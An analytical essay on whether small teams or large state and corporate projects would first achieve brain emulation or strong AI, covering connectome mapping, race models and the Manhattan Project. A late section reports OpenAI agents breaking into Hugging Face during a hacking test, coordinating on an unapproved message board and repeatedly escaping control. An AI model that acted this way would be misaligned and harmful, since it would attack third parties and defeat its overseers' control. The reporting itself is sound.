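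The alternative is to give every copy a full vote and have the public limit how many copies anyone may make, much as countries limit immigration. An emulated person would then have the final say on whether they are paused, edited or deleted, but not on how many copies they make, because each new copy would reduce the weight of everyone else's vote.

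## Whether a small team could be first

Yudkowsky's careful team has to be small, and Forethought's forecast of a hasty takeover assumes that officials will notice a leading project before it succeeds. Both ideas depend on how many people and how much equipment the first success will require. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the technical route largely determines the size of the project, and that its size affects whether a government can detect it in advance.

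### Bostrom on size and detection

Bostrom expected emulation to take a large, well-funded project, because it needs many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. AI was harder to judge. It would also need a large project if engineers had to tune many parts and load them with knowledge by hand, but a small team might manage it if it depended only on getting a few basic principles right. Bostrom did not rule out a lone hacker. A small group was more likely to make the final breakthrough if most earlier progress was in published papers or open-source software, because it could build on that work.

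The people who build a system may not decide what happens to it. Bostrom's example was the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and plant operators. Its scientists answered to the US military, and the military answered to an elected government. A few rich backers could in principle direct a workforce that large.

Bostrom thought governments would probably want to take over any project on their territory that neared success. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking for such projects. In a passage that Carrigan (2023) quotes, Bostrom predicted that they would start looking once respected scientists believed superintelligence might be near, and that a promising project could then be "promptly nationalized".

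Government agencies would find an emulation project more easily than an AI project. Emulation needs physical equipment, whereas Bostrom wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer. An emulation would also probably follow a visible series of smaller successes, while a breakthrough in AI might come with little warning. Agencies could still identify most serious AI researchers from their papers, conference talks and degrees, but researchers could disguise a secret project as ordinary software development.

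Since then, brain research has mostly gone as Bostrom expected, and AI has not.

### The promise of a simulated human brain

The best-known attempt to simulate a whole human brain, the Human Brain Project, grew out of Blue Brain, which Henry Markram led at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Blue Brain began in 2005 and aimed to build a digital rodent brain, according to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Markram then proposed the Human Brain Project as a European project and said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Part of the case was medical, and Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* quotes Markram's claim that two billion people live with mental disorders and that the drugs for them are largely "empirical". Politicians also saw a chance to win a "brain race" against the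 United States, China and Japan.

The European Commission launched the Human Brain Project in October 2013 as one of its first two "flagships" (the other was on the material graphene) and promised it €1 billion. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues record in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024) that the proposal's final aim was "to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

The project was in trouble within a year. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and a network of 18 laboratories left. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a *Nature* article, reports that more than 150 scientists then signed a protest letter to the Commission. Pipa and colleagues put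 the eventual number at several hundred. The signatories thought the project was badly managed and partly off course, and asked for an independent steering committee. Markram's explanation was that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

In September 2014 the project's board set up a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. The following February, before the mediators had reported, the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body. In their report, published in March 2015, the mediators told the project to choose concrete goals it could reach in the time available, do fewer things, bring back cognitive neuroscience, open part of the budget to outsiders and describe its aims honestly. The project accepted all of these recommendations. Its senior management changed several more times between 2016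 and 2020.

The project received €607 million and ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. Scientific American says that €406 million of this came from the EU, while Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding. About 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries produced over 3,000 publications and much useful science. They made a three-dimensional atlas of some 200 brain regions and used it to find six regions of the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before. They built two computers with brain-like circuits and opened them to outside users. In a trial with 356 patients at 11 French hospitals, they tested whether a model built from a patient's brain scans can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. They also left EBRAINS, an online platform with data, models and software for other brain researchers.

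Pipa and four other experts evaluated the project for the Commission. They called the results "impressive" and reported that it had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. But they wrote that the work of linking cells to behaviour is still at an early stage, and that few researchers have the computers to simulate large models cell by cell. Some participants were harsher. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who belonged to the project, told *Nature*: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the letter, had expected ten years' work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and did not see one. Both assessments are fair, because the project did well against the aims it adopted after 2015 but did not achieve Markram's.

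The Human Brain Project never really tried the method that emulation requires, so its record does not show that a large public project cannot build one. For its atlas, researchers cut brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, hundreds of times thicker than the sections used for a connectome, so the atlas cannot show how individual neurons connect. The project was also closer to a federation of small teams than to a Manhattan Project. Divided evenly, its €607 million comes to about €390,000 a year for each institution, enough for a few researchers and their equipment.

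Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that the project would have won its money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, officials rewarded the promise that their own scientific community found least credible. A ministry that wanted to fund the first emulation would face the same problem, because the people most willing to promise one by a fixed date might know the least about the difficulties.

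### Paying for tools instead

The United States began its own programme in the same year and promised much less. President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013 with $100 million of public and private money, according to UCSF's *President Obama Unveils Brain Mapping Project* (2013). *BRAIN 2025*, a plan by a working group of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recommended raising spending to $400 million a year over six years and then to $500 million a year for another six. At the higher rate, the initiative would spend as much in about 16 months as the Human Brain Project received in a decade.

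NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Funded Awards* lists grants for toolmakers, trainees, individual laboratories and large teams, and the initiative did not have to deliver a single model. Its director, John Ngai, defends the emphasis on tools and data by arguing that big science need not mean "moonshots" when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. This approach suits emulation for now, since nobody knows which scanning method will prove best or how much biological detail a model needs.

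The American initiative is also hard to compare with Europe's Human Brain Project. The European project failed in public because it had a deadline for simulating a brain, whereas a programme that funds better microscopes cannot fail in that way. Neither programme has emulated any brain, but the American money helped pay for a complete map of a fly's brain, which other people could build on.

### What it took to map a fly

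The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge published the first connectome of any animal in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. Nothing much larger followed for a long time. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) write in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* that larger maps remained hypothetical for lack of technology until a "small community of researchers" began to change this in the 2000s.

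That small community needed a lot of help. In 2013 Davi Bock's team at the Janelia Research Campus, which belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, soaked the poppy-seed-sized brain of one female fruit fly in a hardening solution. By 2018 the team had cut it into 7,050 slices and taken 21 million pictures, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly’s Brain*. Researchers at Princeton University then developed AI to trace the neurons and organised a consortium called FlyWire to correct the AI's many mistakes. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, the consortium's 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories, together with volunteers from the public, spent about 33 person-years on corrections.

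The finished map, published in October 2024, has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Its funding, like its authorship, was mixed. A release reprinted by SciTechDaily lists the BRAIN Initiative, two privately endowed centres at Princeton and several other public and private funds.

Two larger maps followed in 2026. Both include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, through which the brain moves the legs. The first, of a female, appeared in *Nature* in June. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* likens the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". US federal agencies, including the BRAIN Initiative, paid for part of this work, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*.

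The second map, of a male fly, came out in *Cell* in September. With 166,700 neurons, it is the largest complete map so far. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour at 44 years. Janelia led the work with Google Research and British partners, and the funders included the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Wellcome Trust and the UK's Medical Research Council. Janelia had first spent nearly a decade improving a type of electron microscope so that it could run uninterrupted for long enough to do the work, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026). Google had worked on the tracing software for about as long. In 2020 the partners had published an intermediate map, covering half a female brain and 25,000 neurons.

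| Map | Year | Neurons | Human checking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a female brain | 2020 | 25,000 | Not stated |
| Whole female brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | 139,255 | About 33 person-years |
| Female brain and nerve cord | 2026 | About 160,000 | Not stated |
| Male brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | About 44 person-years |

The 44 person-years spent checking the male fly's map come to about half an hour per neuron, at 2,000 working hours a year. A human brain has roughly 500,000 times as many neurons, so checking a human map at the same rate would take about 23 million person-years. Google's PATHFINDER would cut this about 80-fold, to around 280,000 person-years, which is still a year's work for twice the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Human neurons are also larger and more tangled than a fly's, so the true figure for today's tools would be higher. Two Google researchers,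 Januszewski and Jain, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that mapping a human brain is "not yet possible".

No small private team could have made the fly maps, but no state directed the work either. A charity paid for years of microscope development without expecting a product, a large company supplied much of the AI, and public agencies supported many of the laboratories that used and corrected the results. The institutions then put the maps online for anyone to use, and Bostrom thought a small group might finish first under that condition.

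### Five people and a public map

In March 2026 Eon Systems appeared to have uploaded a fruit fly. The company's Michael Andregg announced the upload on 8 March, and in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) he claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a model that used little more than the FlyWire wiring and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. In the company's video, a simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and starts to eat.

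Two days later, Eon Systems published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which credits five people and describes the result as an integration of parts others had already published. The brain came from the FlyWire map and a 2024 model of it by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. In that model, each of about 140,000 neurons adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated total, and fires if the total passes a threshold. A second academic group built the model of the visual system, and a third built the body, which has 87 joints and is modelled on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals from the body to the brain and sends the brain's signals back to the body.

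The connection from brain to body is the weakest part of the model. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain. Eon reads a handful of them, using one pair for turning and another type for speed. Separate software, already trained to imitate a walking fly, works out how to move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect the movement. The visual system has so little effect on what the simulated fly does that Eon calls the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'". Hunger and hormones are largely missing.

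Neuroscientists objected that a fly built this way might walk no matter what brain it had. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had been preparing a test of this, which it released about two weeks after Eon's announcement. The team connected a simulated fly's body to the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and got the fly to walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network connected to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly. Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model did better than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, said the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

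The objection applies more to Eon's demonstration than to the idea behind it. In October 2026 seven researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the comparison that Eon had left out (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). They used the new female map, which includes the nerve cord, and did not train the network. One fixed rule set the activity of the sensory neurons from smells and approaching objects, and another moved the simulated body's legs according to the activity of the leg neurons. The researchers released 20 simulated flies in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls.

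With the real wiring, the flies reached 95% of the sources. When the team shuffled the connections, so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners, the flies reached 18%. When the team replayed the successful flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, the figure fell to 2%. The wiring therefore accounted for much of the flies' success, although the researchers' rules still determined how neural activity became a step or a turn.

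The same experiments showed clear limits. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, setting the pass mark for each in advance, and seven passed. One failed because two neurons communicate through an electrical junction that the map does not include. In the raw model, any smell activated about 68% of the cells that store memories of smells, compared with 5–10% in a living fly. The team could bring this close to the natural range only by weakening one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength.

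They knew what to correct because biologists have spent decades finding out what individual fly neurons do. Nobody has a comparable catalogue for the human brain, and researchers cannot ethically make one by switching living people's neurons on and off. A small team with a human connectome could see that its model behaved strangely, but might not know which of 170 trillion synapses to adjust.

A public wiring diagram doesn't guarantee a quick emulation, even of a simple animal. Researchers have had the diagram for the worm C. elegans for 40 years, and anyone with a laptop could work on it. They still have no faithful emulation of the worm, partly because signals in the living animal don't travel as the wiring predicts. Small teams have been held back by not knowing how the neurons behave, rather than by a lack of access to the diagram or to computers.

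### What an intelligence agency would notice

The teams behind these projects all publicised their work. Markram publicly promised Europe a simulated brain, Eon posted its fly on social media, and the makers of the fly maps published their data. Brain research depends on donors, grants and investors, so its leaders have good reason to advertise. Shiu told The Transmitter that Eon partly wanted to show people something exciting that was "not science fiction".

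An official would find it harder to tell real progress from publicity. Stanford's Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, for example, sounds much closer to a human emulation than Eon's fly. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, are funding it, with further money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, according to The Transmitter. Over five years, the team will collect an average of about 140 hours of recordings from each volunteer. In the first of ten campaigns, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, try to remember them and describe what they experienced, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026).

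The team will use one scanner that locates activity to about a millimetre and another that times it to about a millisecond. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains an average of about 70,000 neurons, so the recordings will blur them together. The team hopes that a model fitted to both kinds of recording and to the volunteers' behaviour will predict activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure. If that works, the model could be very useful to doctors, but it would still be a simulation because it would not reveal which neurons connect to which.

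Supercomputer simulations can mislead in the same way. Scientists have run a model of the mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, but like the Fudan University run, this was mainly a test of computing capacity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on it, says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* that such simulations run effectively "with enough computing power".

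A better indicator is the size of the largest complete connectome. It grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 3,000 in a fly larva in 2023, and then to 139,255 and 166,700 in adult flies. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, over 400 times as many as the larger fly connectome, and a human brain has over 1,000 times as many as a mouse brain. A government that saw somebody complete a mouse connectome would have plenty of warning before anyone completed a human one, as Bostrom expected.

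The connectome would be a poor indicator of progress in understanding how neurons change, because a laboratory could work this out with ordinary equipment and keep it secret. If human scans already existed, as in the most sudden case in Sandberg's model, a small team that solved the problem could build a working emulation without buying any microscopes. An agency that wanted warning of this would have to watch for anyone who had a human scan and was renting enough chips to run the emulation.

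### Strong AI outgrew the personal computer

In 2014 it was reasonable for Bostrom to be unsure whether a small team could be first to strong AI, but it is now clear that work at the frontier takes a large organisation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's amended filing for a stock-market listing. Its costs also jumped, and it returned to an operating loss. Anthropic's revenue over four days now equals the funding the Human Brain Project received in ten years.

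Anthropic started in 2021 as a small group of former OpenAI employees. They knew how to build leading models, but had to become a very large company to keep doing so. Bostrom thought small teams had a better chance if AI rested on a few basic principles. The main principles behind today's systems are fairly simple, and a capable graduate student can learn them from published papers, but applying them at the necessary scale costs billions. Published research therefore helps a small team far less than Bostrom expected, unless somebody finds a method that needs much less computing.

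Such a method is possible, and AI that does research could help a few people find it. But the large companies have more of that AI and more chips to run it on, so it would usually help them more. A small team's best chance would be an idea that the large companies had dismissed, and the team would have to stay ahead once they noticed it.

The physical difference that Bostrom saw between AI and emulation has therefore mostly disappeared. Both now need data centres, and a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its finances. Officials can easily identify the leading AI developers, but it is much harder to find out what their unreleased models can do. Even the AI Futures Project, which studies the subject full time, had not expected a speed-up as large as the one it inferred at Anthropic. Bostrom's other warning about AI, that a breakthrough is hard to forecast, still holds even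 though the projects are too big to hide.

### Which stages need industrial scale

A small team could be the first to emulate a fly. The maps are public, and djbinder's estimates, scaled down, imply that a model with 50 million synapses would need about a hundredth of one AI chip. Eon and the Santa Cruz group have already shown that five to seven people can build such a model. The remaining work is mostly careful measurement and testing, which many small laboratories can share.

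For a human brain, the stages differ greatly in the scale they require:

| Stage | How it went for the fly | A small team's prospects with a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving and scanning | One well-funded institute took about five years for the first whole brain | None without thousands of microscopes and over a thousand workers |
| Tracing and checking | Universities and Google wrote the software; hundreds of people corrected it | Could write better software, but not process the images or check the whole map |
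| Learning how neurons respond and change | Many laboratories over decades | Could make a key discovery; the full set of measurements needs many laboratories or one very large one |
| Assembling and testing the model | Five to seven people | Good, if somebody else supplies the data |
| Running it | Less than one chip | Would have to rent 10,000 to 40,000 chips |

The scan is the main barrier for a small team, because nobody has a human connectome it could use. Such a team can write tracing software and rent computers by the hour, and E11 Bio's work on protein barcodes suggests that a small organisation can also improve the labelling. Several start-ups could each improve one step without any of them coming close to building an emulation alone.

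If a public programme or a consortium made a human brain map and published it, as the fly researchers did with theirs, a team the size of Eon's with a large cloud-computing budget might build the first working emulation. Thousands of other people would have done most of the work. The institution that paid for the map would have no control over the result unless it had attached conditions to the data. It could avoid this by keeping the map private, but would then have to finish the work itself or choose who could.

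A small group could also build an emulation by hiring a large workforce. Schons estimates that a human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, which the world's very richest people could afford, and the Stanford project shows that individual donors will pay for ambitious brain research. Only the leadership of such a group would be small. Its microscopes and data centre would be as easy to find as a government's, and the state where it built them could stop the scan.

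## Which setting would take more care

A project that can afford to build an emulation or strong AI may still build it carelessly, especially if it expects a rival to finish first. States, companies and joint projects would all face pressure from rivals, though perhaps not equally.

### A race in numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability between zero and a maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

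A team's choice depends on how much it minds losing to a rival. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has an ability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and both know this. Their enmity is 1. If A took every precaution, its score would be below zero and B could overtake it. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where B no longer gains by trying to overtake it. A's score is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which B could match only by abandoning all precautions and making disaster certain. A wins, but its safety level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

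If the enmity is only 0.5, A can raise its safety level to 0.6. B could draw level with a safety level of 0.3, but a 30% chance of its own success is worth no more to B than a 60% chance of A's success, which it values half as much as its own. The risk falls to 40%. When abilities are public, the leader's safety level is always its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the risk is highest when the race is close and the enmity is high.

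Averaging over all possible abilities between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safest when no team can tell whether it is ahead, because each team then has little reason to think that cutting corners will change the result. Extra teams usually add danger, except when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. With abilities ranging up to 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

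The model doesn't include ownership, but the table can still help judge a merger. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 merge into two national projects with an enmity of 1. If abilities are public, the risk stays at 67%. If enmity had stayed at 0.5, the risk would have fallen to 42%. This supports Hadshar and Davidson's doubt that merging Western projects would do much to reduce racing overall. It also favours a joint project with the rival, which would reduce both the number of teams and the hostility between them. States are probably more hostile to one another than companies are, since a losing company's shareholders can still buy the winner's product, but nobody has measured this.

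### When luck matters, and when people play

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves that chance. They also find that public knowledge of each side's ability is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are very decisive. In their main example, with abilities between 0 and 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer once a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance of winning.

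An early race to emulate a brain would probably be relatively safe, because nobody knows which scanning method will work best, so a small lead would guarantee little, and rivals could see one another's microscopes. The race would become more dangerous if human scans already existed and only the rules by which the brain learns were missing, because one secret discovery might then decide the winner.

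States can also race against a rival that is barely competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production in 1957, and the US Air Force believed the claim. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Americans still built more than 1,000 by 1965.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum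 of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. Looking for other patterns afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafely after an opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment is a loose guide to how laboratories would behave, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. It still gives some reason to doubt that builders will become careful just because the danger grows.

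### Turning a lead into time to think

A project with a long lead has time to slow down. In her Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that emulations could greatly extend that time. She gave the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If a project with that lead had emulations that ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand subjective years to work out how to build strong AI safely.

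That speed now looks far out of reach. At djbinder's upper estimate of five times human speed, a four-year lead would give 20 years of thought. Four years is also a long lead by today's standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that only a few months usually separate the leading American AI companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). At five times human speed, a three-month lead gives 15 months of thought and a one-year lead gives five years.

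How much research emulations can do depends on their number as well as their speed. At five times human speed, djbinder's 20 emulations on 1% of the world's AI chips would do as much thinking as 100 people, at a cost of $3.5–14 billion a year. A hundred human researchers paid a million dollars a year each would cost $100 million. Unless emulations become far cheaper, a project that wants more safety research should hire people instead.

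Emulations might still be worth having for other reasons. In an abstract on the same subject, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggests that psychologists could help choose whom to scan, and that institutions for emulations could be designed in advance around what we know about human motives. Fast emulations could also monitor less humanlike AI. And because they would have more time to think for each unit of computing power, they might put more effort into understanding AI and less into building larger systems. This last advantage would be very small if emulations ran at only five times human speed. For example, if the world's computing power doubled every year, an emulation would experience a doubling every five years, which is still fast.

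In the talk, Salamon warned that a world with emulations would soon change, because emulated researchers could design strong AI sooner than human ones. She shared the worry about spillovers into brain-like AI, and was least sure that emulation could be made to come first. Some of the safety advantages also depend on testing a person, restarting them from a saved copy and testing them again. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this, and Bradley and Saad's account of Emma shows how strong those objections are.

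The abstract also reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The "vast majority" of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to strong AI. The abstract doesn't give the numbers or the wording of the question. The participants were likely already interested in emulation, and they answered long before anyone knew how modern AI would develop. The poll is evidence that the idea was popular among enthusiasts, but it has no bearing on whether a state or a company should do the work.

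Salamon's argument depends on the leader choosing to use its lead to work on safety. Some real-world leaders have been a few months ahead, and others several years.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The hack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on an unapproved message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

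California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to give investigators full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that every major AI laboratory faces it (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI was negligent, but the break-in is not in dispute. It happened during a test, when a careful developer would expect trouble.

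Anthropic's conduct that autumn looks better. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will try waiting 14 days before using that model to help build better ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

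Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four.

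Both Amodei and the forecasters could be right. Six weeks may be enough to improve the security of a model that doesn't exist yet, even if it barely delays dangerous AI. The delay shows that a company under commercial pressure will give up some time for safety, though this one thinks it can give up only a little.

In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research, chosen for the laboratories' joint benefit, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter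 of its computing power to safety, but leaving them free to race, would cut the risk only to 54%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these are illustrations, not forecasts. The result also depends on steady progress in safety research while capabilities are held back. If safety research made no progress, a slower pace could mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems. But the model gives a clear reason why restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all of them: its rivals slow down only part of the way.

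Gan finds that complete openness would have the same effect as the common rule. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. This supports open development, as does Eckersley and Sandberg's argument about computer security. But real companies publish late and withhold a good deal, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

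Amodei is more hopeful about the influence of a single company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, but less so for a long pause, which rivals could use to catch up. Amodei himself wants legislation to set the pace, as do many employees of leading AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them wrote that every company, and every country, is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

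### What the Manhattan Project did

The wartime atomic bomb project, the usual model for a government-led programme, also faced a possible catastrophe. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to delay so that physicists could do more calculations and tests. The project investigated the danger properly, and the calculations showed that such a fire was very unlikely. It then went ahead with the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, though Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the test.

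Emery-Xu and colleagues put this partly down to uncertainty about Germany. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support the research, said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". But fear of Germany cannot explain the last stage of the project. Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before Trinity. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project over this, but nearly everyone else carried on, with Japan now the target. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader becomes more careful when its nearest rival drops far behind, but the Manhattan Project kept up its pace.

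Careless habits also continued after the war. Two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, had separate fatal accidents while bringing a plutonium core close to a chain reaction by hand. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, when there was no longer a military reason to hurry.

Secrecy made some of the work more dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing material in ways that could have set off a chain reaction, because the Army had not told them enough to recognise the danger. Officers relaxed the secrecy after Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless they did. The Army neither warned nor evacuated people living near the Trinity site before the test, and fallout drifted over their homes and ranches.

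The secrecy also failed against the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most after the war. At least three people at Los Alamos passed it information. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come with the British team and gave away the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Los Alamos was isolated, with armed guards and censored mail, but Fuchs had permission to be there. Aschenbrenner's plan for sealed facilities and extreme vetting is meant to stop spies like him, and a modern project would have better tools for catching them, but the most famous example of a secure government project still lost its central secret to an insider.

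Salamon's four-year lead is the gap between Trinity and that Soviet test, and it would presumably have been longer without the spies. The United States did not use the lead to slow down. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, but it kept building bombs during the talks, which failed.

### Public and private conduct compared

We can't safely conclude from these cases that states are more reckless than companies, or the reverse. The Manhattan Project built a weapon during a world war, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell products in peacetime. If the Army had run a civilian laboratory in 2026, or a company had built the bomb in 1944, the results might have been different. The cases also come from a single country. Secret work under a dictatorship can go much worse, as it did when anthrax leaked from a Soviet biological-weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and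 killed scores of people.

No one can compare how often accidents happen in the two settings, either. The world learned of the Hugging Face attack within weeks, partly because the victim was another company. An accident inside a secret state laboratory might stay hidden for decades, so a government project could look safer only because less is known about it. The alleged 80 losses of control don't help with the comparison, because nobody has a similar count for a state project or knows how many tests OpenAI ran.

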